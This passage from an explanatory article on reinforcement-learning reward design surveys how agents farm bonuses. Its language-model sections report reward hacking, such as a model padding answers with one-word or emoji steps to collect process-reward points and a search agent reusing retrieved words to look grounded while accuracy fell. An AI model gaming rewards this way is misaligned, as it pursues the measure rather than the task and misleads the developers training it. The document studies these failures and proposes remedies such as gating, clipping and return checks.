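Tercan and Prabhu found related failures in a version of Q-learning that uses thresholds, which can fail to reach the goal in tasks where reaching it ranks above the quality of the route. Ordinary Q-learning relies on an equation that builds the value of a state from the values of the states that follow, and that equation doesn't hold when objectives are ranked this way. They propose adjusting the policy directly instead. Each update improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, in a direction that preserves the objectives ranked above it.

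Skalse and colleagues tested their algorithms mainly on tasks with safety as the first objective. In a large grid with dangerous squares, one algorithm was the safest of all the methods but earned no reward, while two others earned more than the existing methods at a similar level of safety. In a simulated road junction, no method collided less often than a random driver, but the lexicographic agents still learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because an agent that can't improve the first objective improves the second.

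The same property can help or harm an agent rewarded for kills and wins. An agent that has never won estimates that every action will earn zero return from winning, so it learns from kills alone. Those rewards guide it early on, and Skalse and colleagues suggest using extra rewards this way without endangering the main objective. But if collecting kills keeps the agent at the camp, it may never get the win that would change its estimates.

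### Selecting weights by the games they win

A designer can also keep the weighted sum and let a second process choose the weights according to the true objective. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) did this for Capture the Flag, a game in which two teams have five minutes to steal each other's flag and carry it back to their own base. Players can tag opponents to send them back to base.

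Under the game's own scoring, a player gets 6 points for capturing a flag, 1 for picking it up, 1 for tagging an opponent, and 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying the flag. Six ordinary tags are therefore worth as much as one capture, and a tagged player soon returns and can be tagged again.

Jaderberg and colleagues let the weights of 13 such events evolve in a population of 30 agents:

1. Each agent starts with its own random weights. Events that should help, such as a capture, get positive weights and harmful ones get negative weights.
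2. The agents play with and against each other, and each learns to maximise its own weighted sum.
3. From time to time, the program compares an agent with another and estimates from past matches which would win.
4. If one is clearly weaker, it copies the other's policy and weights. Each copied weight then has a 5 percent chance of going up or down by 20 percent.
5. The agent plays at least 1,000 games before its weights can change again.

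Within a match, an agent may still try to collect points instead of winning. But an agent that keeps tagging opponents and loses gets replaced, along with the reward weights that made it play that way. When a win is worth 12.5 kills, an agent choosing among policies A, B and C plays B. If a 20 percent increase raises the value of a win to 15 kills, the agent plays A instead. Agents that play A win more often, so they get copied.

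The trained agents won more often than strong human players on maps that neither had seen. An agent trained by self-play on the game's default points stopped improving below that level, and one rewarded only for the match result learned nothing. This is probably because untrained agents capture so few flags that most of their games end in a draw. In Dota 2, where every finished game has a winner, an agent rewarded only for the result did learn.

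The successful agents also had a more elaborate memory, so comparing them with human players doesn't show how much the evolved weights contributed. It is better to compare two simpler versions that both used a population and the same network, since only one had evolved weights. In a test without opponents, pairs with evolved weights captured an average of 23 flags per match, while pairs trained on the default points captured 14. The full agents captured 37. This test measured how well agents work together to fetch flags, which is only part of winning.

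The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Each of the 30 agents trained on about 450,000 five-minute games, or more than four years of play. A less ambitious project could use fewer agents and shorter training, but it would still have to train an agent with each set of weights for long enough to show whether the agent wins.

Selection also works only if agents' win rates differ. In Capture the Flag, agents faced opponents of similar skill from the population, so better agents could win more often as soon as they started capturing flags. In a game like NetHack, which agents hardly ever win, all 30 would have a win rate of zero, and the program would have no basis for choosing between their weights. The designer would then have to select on something agents achieve more often, such as reaching deeper levels, and agents could learn to exploit that measure too.

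## Does the same problem arise when language models are trained?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next piece of text is an action. An episode is one complete answer, or one task that the model works on over many turns with tools such as a search engine. The model earns the terminal reward for a correct final answer or a passed test. Developers often add bonuses for sound reasoning steps, useful tool calls, the right format or partial progress.

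The agent at the enemy camp could farm points only because the camp kept sending out soldiers. A language model can create its own repeatable events by writing another step or running another search, until it reaches a length limit.

### Points for reasoning steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained small models to solve mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 5 points. A second model, called a process reward model, gave each reasoning step up to 1 point according to whether the work so far looked correct. Leaving aside a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the return was

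5 · (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + the sum of all step scores

In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a number sequence. It wrote five vague steps, such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98 each. It then wrote steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. The ones shown scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but 25 to 42 such steps earn as much as a correct answer, and the return reached 146.42.

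Before training, the model solved 24.9 percent of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6 percent. Adding the step scores lowered accuracy to 11.2 percent after one pass through the training data. Normalising the step scores only delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.7 percent after two passes and 12.4 percent after five.

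A fixed penalty for each step might seem an easy repair. Gao and colleagues checked this by padding correct solutions with repeated or meaningless text, and found that a padded solution could still score higher than the original. They proposed two other remedies:

- *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each step score and replaces any positive result with zero. If the threshold is 0.5, an empty step that scores 0.15 loses 0.35 points and a good step earns nothing, so padding can't raise the return.
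- *Delta* pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step gets its full score, and the last step gets nothing because the reward for a correct answer covers it.

With Delta, the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up, as in potential-based shaping, so the total equals the score of the first step. For example, if the steps before the last one score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, they earn 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, which adds up to 0.9. Adding a hundred empty steps afterwards would not change this total. The model still has some incentive to write a first step that scores well, but this can't earn more than 1 point.

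Together, the two remedies gave an accuracy of 31.4 percent. They prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added less than one percentage point to the accuracy achieved by training on correct answers. These experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* still lists both remedies as ways to stop models from padding their answers.

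### A search agent that behaved well and answered badly

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions using a search tool. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms. The main one was F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the words of the answer match a reference answer. The agent also earned points for *grounding*, which meant using words from the retrieved passages in its answer. It lost points for the number of searches, for repeated searches and for malformed tool calls.

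After 500 training steps, the agent gave exactly the right answer to 26.8 percent of held-out questions. After 1,000 steps that share had fallen to 19.9 percent, while the training reward was about 0.50 and grounding had risen to about 88 percent. Around step 1,302, the agent's outputs became so long that training broke down. Verma doubled the length limit, but training broke down again at step 1,416.

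Verma describes the agent as searching a lot, but the log for step 1,000 shows about one search per question. Grounding has a maximum and three of the other terms are penalties, so the agent couldn't have collected points without limit. It seems to have found an easy way to look competent by searching once and reusing the words it found. Verma blames the structure of the reward rather than its weights. Each term counted whether or not the answer was right, so changing the weights would only have led the agent to a different shortcut.

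The remedy was to make the other terms count only when the answer is right. If B is the weighted total of the four terms other than F1, the new reward is

F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · B

The function σ rises smoothly from 0.5 when F1 is 0 to 0.73 when F1 is 1. In the table, good behaviour is assumed to be worth 0.5 points.

| Answer | F1 | B | Plain sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, well behaved | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
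| Half right, well behaved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Right, careless | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right, well behaved | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.37 |

If the rewards for correctness and behaviour are simply added, a half-right answer with good behaviour scores the same as a right answer without it. A gate that makes the behaviour reward depend on correctness gives them different scores. Verma preferred a smooth gate to an on-off rule because it still provides some guidance on behaviour when an answer is almost correct.

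The gate also removes the penalties when the answer is wrong, so an agent that makes fifty searches loses points for them only if it answers correctly. If the penalties came to more than about 1.37 points, a correct answer would score lower than a wrong one, so a designer has to keep them small.

According to Verma, the gate stopped the reward hacking, but how much accuracy it recovered is less clear. Two evaluations of the best later agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and Verma does not resolve the disagreement. The learning algorithm also changed between versions, which makes the gate's effect on accuracy harder to isolate.

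### Paying a model to start other agents

In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot describes how it trained a model to divide a task among several sub-agents that work at the same time. The main model, called the orchestrator, received

λ₁ · (reward for starting sub-agents) + λ₂ · (share of subtasks finished) + (reward for the final result)

Orchestrators tend to do all the work themselves, so Moonshot rewarded them for starting sub-agents. With that bonus alone, an orchestrator could earn reward by starting many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The bonus for finished subtasks is meant to prevent this, but it could encourage the orchestrator to hand out trivial subtasks, since those are the easiest to finish. Moonshot lowered the weights on both bonuses, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so that only the final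 result counted at the end. Kimi's announcement of the model describes this as encouraging parallel work early and gradually shifting the focus to success.

Moonshot also limited the time an attempt could take, measured in steps and counting only the slowest sub-agent at each stage. Suppose a job takes 40 steps. If four sub-agents do ten steps each and the orchestrator needs one step to start them, the count is 11. If one sub-agent does all 40 while the other three do nothing, the count is 41. Extra sub-agents therefore help only if they share the work, and this remains true after the bonuses are gone.

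Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training, but that doesn't show how much the bonuses contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Moonshot hasn't disclosed how quickly it withdrew the bonuses.

Moonshot used a form of gating to get shorter answers. In every other phase of training, a correct answer earned its reward only if it stayed within a length budget. This rule applied only to problems the model already solved often enough, so the reward did not favor brevity over learning to solve a problem. In a test on an earlier model, the method shortened outputs by 25 to 30 percent with almost no loss of performance.

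### Partial credit when every attempt fails

Bonuses that depend on success leave GRPO, the group-based algorithm described earlier, with nothing to learn from when every attempt at a task fails, just as rewarding only success does. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the share of groups of G attempts in which all of them fail is

(1 − p)^G

With eight attempts, that is 66 percent of groups if p is 5 percent, and 92 percent if p is 1 percent.

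These figures come from Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, who trained agents on long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a shop's sales database from damaged files. Their program first generates the correct data and then damages a copy for the agent to repair. Because it knows what every intermediate result should look like, it can score the agent's files after each turn. The score, Φ, runs from 0 to 1, and a stage of the work gets no more credit than the stages it depends on. An attempt earns

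(1 if it passes the final test, otherwise 0) + 0.25 · Φ(final files)

The agent gets the second part in steps, as its score changes. If it undoes some of its work and then redoes it, it loses points and earns them back, so it gains nothing.

This resembles potential-based shaping, but that method requires the final potential to be zero. With that requirement, the bonuses would add up to zero in every attempt, because every attempt here starts with Φ = 0, and a group of failures would again have equal totals. Hu and colleagues deliberately keep the final score, which gives up the guarantee that the bonuses leave the best policy unchanged.

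A passing attempt earns 1.25 points and a failed one at most 0.25, so a single failure never scores higher than a pass. But the wrong approach can still earn more on average, as the cautious plan did in the large StarCraft battles. An approach that always gets 90 percent of the way without passing earns 0.225 points per attempt, while one that passes one time in ten and achieves nothing otherwise averages 0.125. Passing more than 20 percent of the time always earns more on average than never passing, but untrained models passed these tasks about one time in ten or less. The danger is probably smaller in practice, because an approach that sometimes passes is likely to make some progress in its failed attempts too.

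Hu and colleagues compared several rewards using a model with 9 billion parameters. The graded score in the table gives credit for partly completed tasks.

| Training reward | Average graded score | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 6% | none |
| Success only | 0.25 | 6% | 16.7 |
| Success and changes in progress | 0.29 | 11% | 9.0 |
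| Success and the current progress score at every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 9.7 |

Success-only training used nearly twice as much computation per step and left the model's performance about the same. The percentages make the gain from partial credit look larger than it is, because the reported fractions correspond to a test of 18 tasks, where 11 percent is two solved tasks and 6 percent is one. The success rate of single attempts rose only from 6 to 7 percent. The graded score improved more clearly, but it rewards partial progress, which gives an advantage to a model trained for it.

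When agents received their current score as a reward at every turn, they could keep collecting reward from a nearly finished task. Agents trained this way worked for longer and more often ran out of space before submitting anything. This version of training also evaluated each action without counting later rewards, so the repeated rewards may not fully explain the behavior.

A 27-billion-parameter model rewarded for changes in progress solved five of the 18 tasks at least once, up from three before training. This matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, two leading commercial models. On another set of 18 difficult tasks, its success rate per attempt rose from 4 to 10 percent. Both gains are measured against the untrained model, so they can't separate the effect of partial credit from that of practising on the new tasks.

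### How a tiny bonus can take over

Partial credit works when every attempt in a group fails, because even a small bonus creates differences between the attempts. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, which Hu and colleagues cite, Wang (2026) found that the same effect can ruin an agent. Wang trained agents in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, where completing a task earned 10 points. At each step, the agent also predicted its next observation and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. These bonuses could total at most 0.1 points per episode, a hundredth of the reward for success.

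Every ALFWorld run that kept this bonus under ordinary GRPO collapsed, and the agents ended up predicting perfectly but completing no tasks. Because they were rewarded for predictability, they drifted towards familiar situations and stayed there until the 50-step limit. A reward for novelty had similarly left the agent in *Pokémon Red* stuck in front of moving flowers.

This happens because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail and earn bonuses of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Their average is 0.05 and their standard deviation is about 0.022, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Making the bonus ten times smaller also makes the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the advantages stay the same. A lone success in a group of four gets about +1.73, so whenever all attempts fail, the prediction bonus has nearly as much influence as a success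 would.

The effect was even stronger in Wang's program, which put up to 200 individual steps into one group and produced advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction. It was also self-reinforcing, because as the agents became more predictable they succeeded less often, which produced more groups in which only the bonus mattered.

Wang then changed one part of the training at a time. The table gives success rates near the end of training for models with 4 billion parameters.

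| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the bonus | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the bonus | 1.0% |
| With the bonus, each reward normalised separately | 31.2% |
| With the bonus, ignoring groups in which every attempt fails | 39.6% |
| With the bonus, withdrawn early | 40.1% |
| With the bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| Without the bonus and without dividing | 52.6% |

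Most of these figures come from a single run, and the evaluation alone adds an uncertainty of about 3 percentage points. The collapse is far too large for that uncertainty to explain. When the bonus was cut to a tenth of its size, the success rate was still only about 1 percent. Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the agent did no better than one trained without the bonus.

Withdrawing the bonus worked only if it happened early. In a run where the bonus shrank more slowly, the agent began to fail when the bonus still had about two thirds of its original weight, and it didn't recover after the bonus was gone.

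Moonshot's algorithm for training Kimi K2.5 subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so lowering λ₁ and λ₂ weakens the bonuses. The same fading schedule might have little effect in ordinary GRPO, which does divide by the standard deviation, on tasks the model can't yet do.

Hu and colleagues do divide by the standard deviation, so their weight of 0.25 also cancels out when every attempt fails. This helps them because their agents can raise the progress score only by doing part of the task, whereas Wang's agents could improve their predictions while doing nothing useful. In another test, Wang replaced the prediction bonus with random rewards that the agent couldn't influence, and success fell to 23.4 percent but not to zero. This suggests that noise alone slows learning and that a complete collapse also requires a bonus the agent can exploit.

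### Changing the weights as the model learns

Fading schedules require the designer to guess when a bonus is no longer needed. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights from the rewards themselves. In each batch of attempts, it divides each reward's standard deviation by its average and makes that reward's weight proportional to the result. A reward that nearly every attempt earns varies little compared with its average, so its weight falls.

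Suppose 90 percent of answers have the right format and 10 percent are correct, with 1 point for each. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.33 for format and 3 for correctness, so correctness gets 90 percent of the total weight. That share falls as the model answers correctly more often. The method is useful when success is rare, but it fails when no attempt succeeds. The correctness reward then doesn't vary, so its weight is zero and the bonuses get all the weight.

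He and colleagues tested the method on models learning to call software tools. Under ordinary GRPO, the reward for correct calls levelled off after 25 to 30 training steps, and the model learned the required format only later. With the new weights, it learned the format sooner. Final accuracy improved by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether they used GRPO or GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. For the smaller model with GRPO, accuracy rose from 32.6 to 33.5 percent. They averaged each result over four evaluations, but that doesn't show how much accuracy would vary if they trained the model again.

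In this task the reward for correctness, the main goal, levelled off first, so the method moved weight from it to the reward for format. That does little harm if the model has learned all it can about correctness. But a reward can also level off because the model is stuck, and the calculation can't distinguish the two cases. He and colleagues let designers multiply the automatic weights by fixed priorities, which would allow them to protect the main goal.

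### Should only the outcome count?

Some researchers avoid these problems by rewarding only the outcome. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), an orchestrator and its sub-agents both learn from the result of the team's whole attempt. The researchers calculate how far parallel work reduces the number of steps that must run one after another, but they don't reward this reduction, so they have no bonus weights to choose or withdraw.

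*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes abandoned attempts to reward reasoning steps using another model's judgement, checks of intermediate values and measures of the model's uncertainty. None helped in tests with three sizes of model and two datasets. Even when a reward looked plausible, it suited only one kind of problem, for example linear algebra but not logic.

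Outcome rewards don't guarantee stable training, however. When Verma trained the search agent on F1 alone, training collapsed and the agent made needless tool calls, which neither earned nor lost points. A small penalty for each call can be useful even when the designer doesn't want to reward intermediate steps.

The evidence on the two sides comes from tasks of very different difficulty. The model that Gao and colleagues trained could already solve about a quarter of its problems, so it received many rewards for correct answers and had little to gain from step scores. Hu and colleagues used tasks that their models almost always failed. Their progress score also compared the agent's files with a known solution, whereas Gao and colleagues used a learned scorer that gave points to an emoji.

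A score this reliable is often unavailable. Hu and colleagues could calculate it because they built each task backwards from its solution. For an unsolved research problem, nobody knows the correct intermediate results, so a developer would have to use a learned scorer or a rough substitute.

A developer who wants to reward only success can have the model attempt each task more times. If the model succeeds 5 percent of the time, 14 attempts give it a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. At a success rate of 1 percent it needs 69 attempts, and at 0.1 percent it needs 693. On long tasks, each attempt may run for many minutes, so using easier practice tasks or a trustworthy measure of progress soon becomes more efficient.

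## How can designers choose reward sizes and notice farming early?

Most designers choose reward sizes by trial and error, like the engineers in the earlier reservoir example. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward this way. Seven of the 24 had caught their agent exploiting a loophole in the reward. Only two had tested a reward by using it to score example episodes.

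### Scoring states instead of episodes

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning design a reward for a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and the agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. Each meal keeps hunger away for one step. The agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and thirst has a 10 percent chance of returning at each step. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of four states.

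Most of them (83 percent) asked how good each state was to be in. One participant decided that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and chose these numbers:

| State | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and keep drinking, even though each number looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in this grid. An agent that gets there without becoming thirsty earns 2.7 points on the way and about 8.7 while it eats, then loses 9 walking back thirsty. The whole trip takes about 28 steps and earns about 2.4 points, while drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4.

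Only 30 percent of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time. One of them noticed that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but their own reward function gave that state 0.5 points.

In all, 53 percent submitted a reward that failed in at least one layout, meaning that the agent ate less under the policy that earned the most reward than under the intended one. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards worked, but only 47 percent worked when the two were as far apart as possible. A longer walk makes staying at the water more attractive, just as a more distant headquarters raised the threshold for the agent at the enemy camp. Designers should therefore test a reward on the layout where the goal is hardest to reach.

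### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

A reward can also work well with one algorithm or with certain settings and badly with others. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate. When they repeated this with other discount factors and learning rates, the correlations between the rankings were only 0.04 to 0.12 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). When they compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards, the correlations were −0.08 to 0.25.

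Chance explains some of this, because they trained only ten agents per reward, but the largest differences persisted when they trained a thousand more. With one reward, agents ate at least four times as much at γ = 0.8 as at γ = 0.99.

The participants often submitted a reward that was worse than one they had already tried. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had abandoned a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a broad definition of overfitting, since a loss with any one algorithm counts. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, the share fell from 68 to 46 percent. The study also used only one small game.

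Some researchers recommend writing the reward twice. The first version defines the task and measures success, and the second helps a particular algorithm learn. A designer can adjust the second as often as necessary without changing what counts as success. In the researchers' study, 97 percent of participants added bonuses to their reward, although every algorithm available to them could learn from a reward given only for eating.

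### Which of two episodes should score higher?

A designer can easily tell that crashing is worse than staying parked, even when it is hard to decide how many points to deduct for a crash. Knox, Allievi and colleagues used such comparisons in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) to test rewards from published research. They calculated the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards they could test gave the car that crashed a higher return.

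Their next test asks how much risk a reward accepts. If a successful trip happens with probability p and a crash otherwise, driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the return. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an example with returns of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. This reward ranks the three outcomes correctly, but p is only 5/6. A car that crashes on one trip in ten still averages 4 points, so it scores higher than a parked car.

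Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that none of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The rewards date from 2017 to 2020, and one was for a racing video game, so they don't describe how companies train cars today. The same calculation applies to games in which a safe bonus competes with a risky win. In the StarCraft example, the indifference point is the 38 percent win rate at which the bold plan overtook the cautious one.

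Researchers may have kept the crash penalties low on purpose, because too large a penalty early in training may teach the agent not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves.

They propose eight checks. Several cover the reward's terms, such as whether an important outcome is missing or whether two terms count the same outcome. To look for loopholes, a designer can take a recorded episode with some unwanted behaviour and edit out that behaviour, changing as little else as possible. If the original has a higher return than the edited version, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that checking for unwanted incentives by hand is impractical in a domain as complex as driving, and calls for automatic tests.

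#### Turning comparisons into a score

Muslimani and colleagues turned the comparison of episodes into a single number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person judges which episode in each pair is better, and a program checks whether the reward gives that episode the higher return. Without ties, the coefficient is the number of matches minus the number of mismatches, divided by the number of pairs. If the returns match the person's judgment on 12 of 15 pairs, the coefficient is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

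In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. All of them saw the returns for pairs of recorded landings, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five. With groups this small, one or two people could account for much of the difference. Even with the coefficient, practitioners changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

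The score covers only the episodes in the set. If nobody has recorded an agent waiting at the enemy camp, a reward for kills could match every judgement and still favour farming. A designer can fix this by adding an invented farming episode to the comparison.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses only invented episodes. Its program might ask whether a designer would prefer a win with no kills or a defeat with 20. The program chooses each question so that the answer will rule out about half of the remaining reward weights. The paper develops the theory but doesn't test it on designers.

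In the battle game, a designer who cares only about winning would choose the win every time, and the weight for kills would shrink towards zero. That weighting matches the designer's goal, but it makes the reward sparse again. The designer still needs a second reward to help the agent learn, as Booth and colleagues recommend.

### When a language model writes the reward

Designers can also ask a language model to write the reward as a short program. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested this mainly on small grid tasks. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. One generated reward added 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5 percent of the time.

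The small bonus can add up to more than the goal reward, which is at most 1 point. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, moving forward on every second step forever is worth about 1 point, and moving forward on every step is worth 2.

The study compared a reward that the model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in response to a single request with one that it revised up to three times. Before each revision, the researchers trained an agent for 500 episodes and told the model how the agent had done. The table shows average success rates over ten training runs.

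| Reward | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor | LavaGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 2.3% | 11.7% | 64.4% |
| Written in one attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% | 38.2% |
| Revised | 97.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |
| Written by people | 100% | 29.2% | 63.1% |

In LavaGap, where the agent has to avoid lava, every set of bonuses gave a lower average than the goal reward alone.

The table probably overstates the benefit of revision, because the revision prompts also warned against common mistakes, such as giving a bonus on every step. In a fairer test, the researchers gave both versions the same warnings and a full description of the task, and started both from the same first reward.

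| Model | DoorKey-8×8, before and after revision | KeyCorridor, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% → 94.6% | 52.1% → 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | 91.1% → 99.9% | 84.2% → 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% → 99.6% | 62.7% → 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Another control suggests that the general warnings accounted for much of the improvement. When Haiku revised its KeyCorridor rewards using only the agent's results, success averaged 11.5 percent. Adding the warnings raised it to 70.7 percent. A specific diagnosis of each failure brought it to 86.7 percent, but that further gain could be due to chance.

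#### A curiosity bonus that was too large

The same study tested a bonus that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and requires no knowledge of the task. One network is trained to predict the output of another, fixed network, and the agent earns more when the prediction is poor, as it usually is in a new situation. A coefficient sets the size of the bonus.

| Coefficient | DoorKey-5×5 | DoorKey-8×8 |
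|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

In the smaller grid, agents without a bonus already succeeded 99.8 percent of the time. The smallest coefficient did no harm there, but it could hardly have improved the result. The larger coefficients badly hurt performance on a task that agents could otherwise learn. In the larger grid, where agents needed help, none of the three coefficients helped. The success rates alone don't show whether the agents farmed novelty or learned too slowly.

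### An alarm for high return and low success

During each trial run, the researchers' program raised an alarm if the average training reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20 percent. This should catch agents that earn points without reaching the goal, like the one walking in circles.

The alarm can also go off when the agent is making progress. In one run on DoorKey-8×8, the model raised the one-time bonuses for the key and the door to 0.5 points each. An agent that had learned to open the door but not yet to reach the goal could then earn 1 point per episode and trigger the alarm.

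When the researchers removed the alarm, success rose from 71 to 100 percent in KeyCorridor and from 93 to 95 percent in DoorKey-8×8. They suspect that false alarms had led the model to change rewards that were already working. But each figure comes from only three runs. Removing a different alarm lowered success in KeyCorridor from 71 to 18 percent, even though that alarm could never have gone off in such short trials. That drop was probably due to chance, which could also explain the smaller rise from removing the first alarm.

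The alarm failed in simulated running and hopping. These tasks have no goal to reach, so the program always recorded a success rate of zero, even though returns could be around 2,000. The alarm went off after every trial, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. An alarm for farming needs a measure of success that can rise when the agent does well.

### A check before training

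Designers can catch some farming with arithmetic before training. Suppose the reward for a new version of the battle game has four terms, and γ is 0.99.

| Event | Points | Can it repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the bridge for the first time | 2 | No |
| Killing a soldier | 1 | Yes, every 10 steps at the camp |
| Capturing the village | 3 | Yes, every 25 steps, because the enemy retakes it |
| Winning | 30 | No, it ends the game |

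1. **List the repeatable events.** Here they are kills and captures. The list should include everything an event triggers, such as gold that earns a reward of its own.
2. **Calculate the best farming return.** By the loop formula, endless kills are worth 9.55 points and endless captures 10.6. If the village is close enough to the camp for the agent to do both, farming is worth about 20.2.
3. **Calculate the return of the quickest win.** If it takes 60 steps, the win is worth 30 × 0.99⁵⁹, or about 16.6 points. Every plan crosses the bridge at the start, so that bonus makes no difference.

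The win is worth more than either loop alone but less than the two together, so the best policy never wins. The designer could raise the reward for winning above 36.5 points or reward only the first capture of the village. The second change reduces what farming earns to about 11.9 points.

That is enough for an agent whose attacks always succeed, but an agent that is still learning often fails. If a failed attack earns nothing, attacking is better than farming only when it succeeds more than about 72 percent of the time. Lowering the reward for a kill to 0.25 points reduces that threshold to about 29 percent, so the agent can fail much more often and still earn more by attacking.

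The designer has to repeat the calculation after any change to γ. At γ = 0.999, even the reduced rewards make farming worth 27.8 points, barely less than the 28.3 for a win. If the game has a time limit and the agent can see the clock, the designer has to calculate with that limit instead of assuming an endless loop.

### Logging each reward beside the win rate

The check covers only the loops a designer thinks of. Suppose nobody noticed that enemy medics revive dead soldiers, so that an agent standing beside them can get a kill every two steps. The designer trains with the reduced rewards and records the average points per game from each kind of event. An invented log might look like this:

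| Games played | Kills | Bridge and village | Wins | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 10% |
| 50,000 | 2 | 4 | 21 | 27 | 70% |
| 100,000 | 35 | 5 | 6 | 46 | 20% |

The total rises throughout, as it did for the MA-Trace agents in StarCraft, while the win rate climbs and then collapses. The kills column shows where the extra points come from and allows a more specific alarm than a fixed limit on the total. The bridge and the village can add at most 5 points, so a lost game that earns 30 must contain many repeated kills. An agent that is only halfway to learning the task would not set off the alarm.

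A log of points doesn't always show which reward drives the agent's choices, because a bonus the agent gets whatever it does can make up most of the total without affecting its behaviour. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) train the network to estimate the future return from each kind of reward separately. They leave out one estimate at a time and measure how much the agent's preferred action would change. In the battle game, a designer who sees the reward for kills gaining influence over the agent's movements could notice farming before the win rate falls.

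The first version of the modified algorithm learned less well than the standard one, but after two corrections it did about as well on simulated control tasks. Simple logging needs no change to the algorithm. While fixing the reward for kills, a designer who also saves copies of the policy can go back to the one that won 70 percent of its games.
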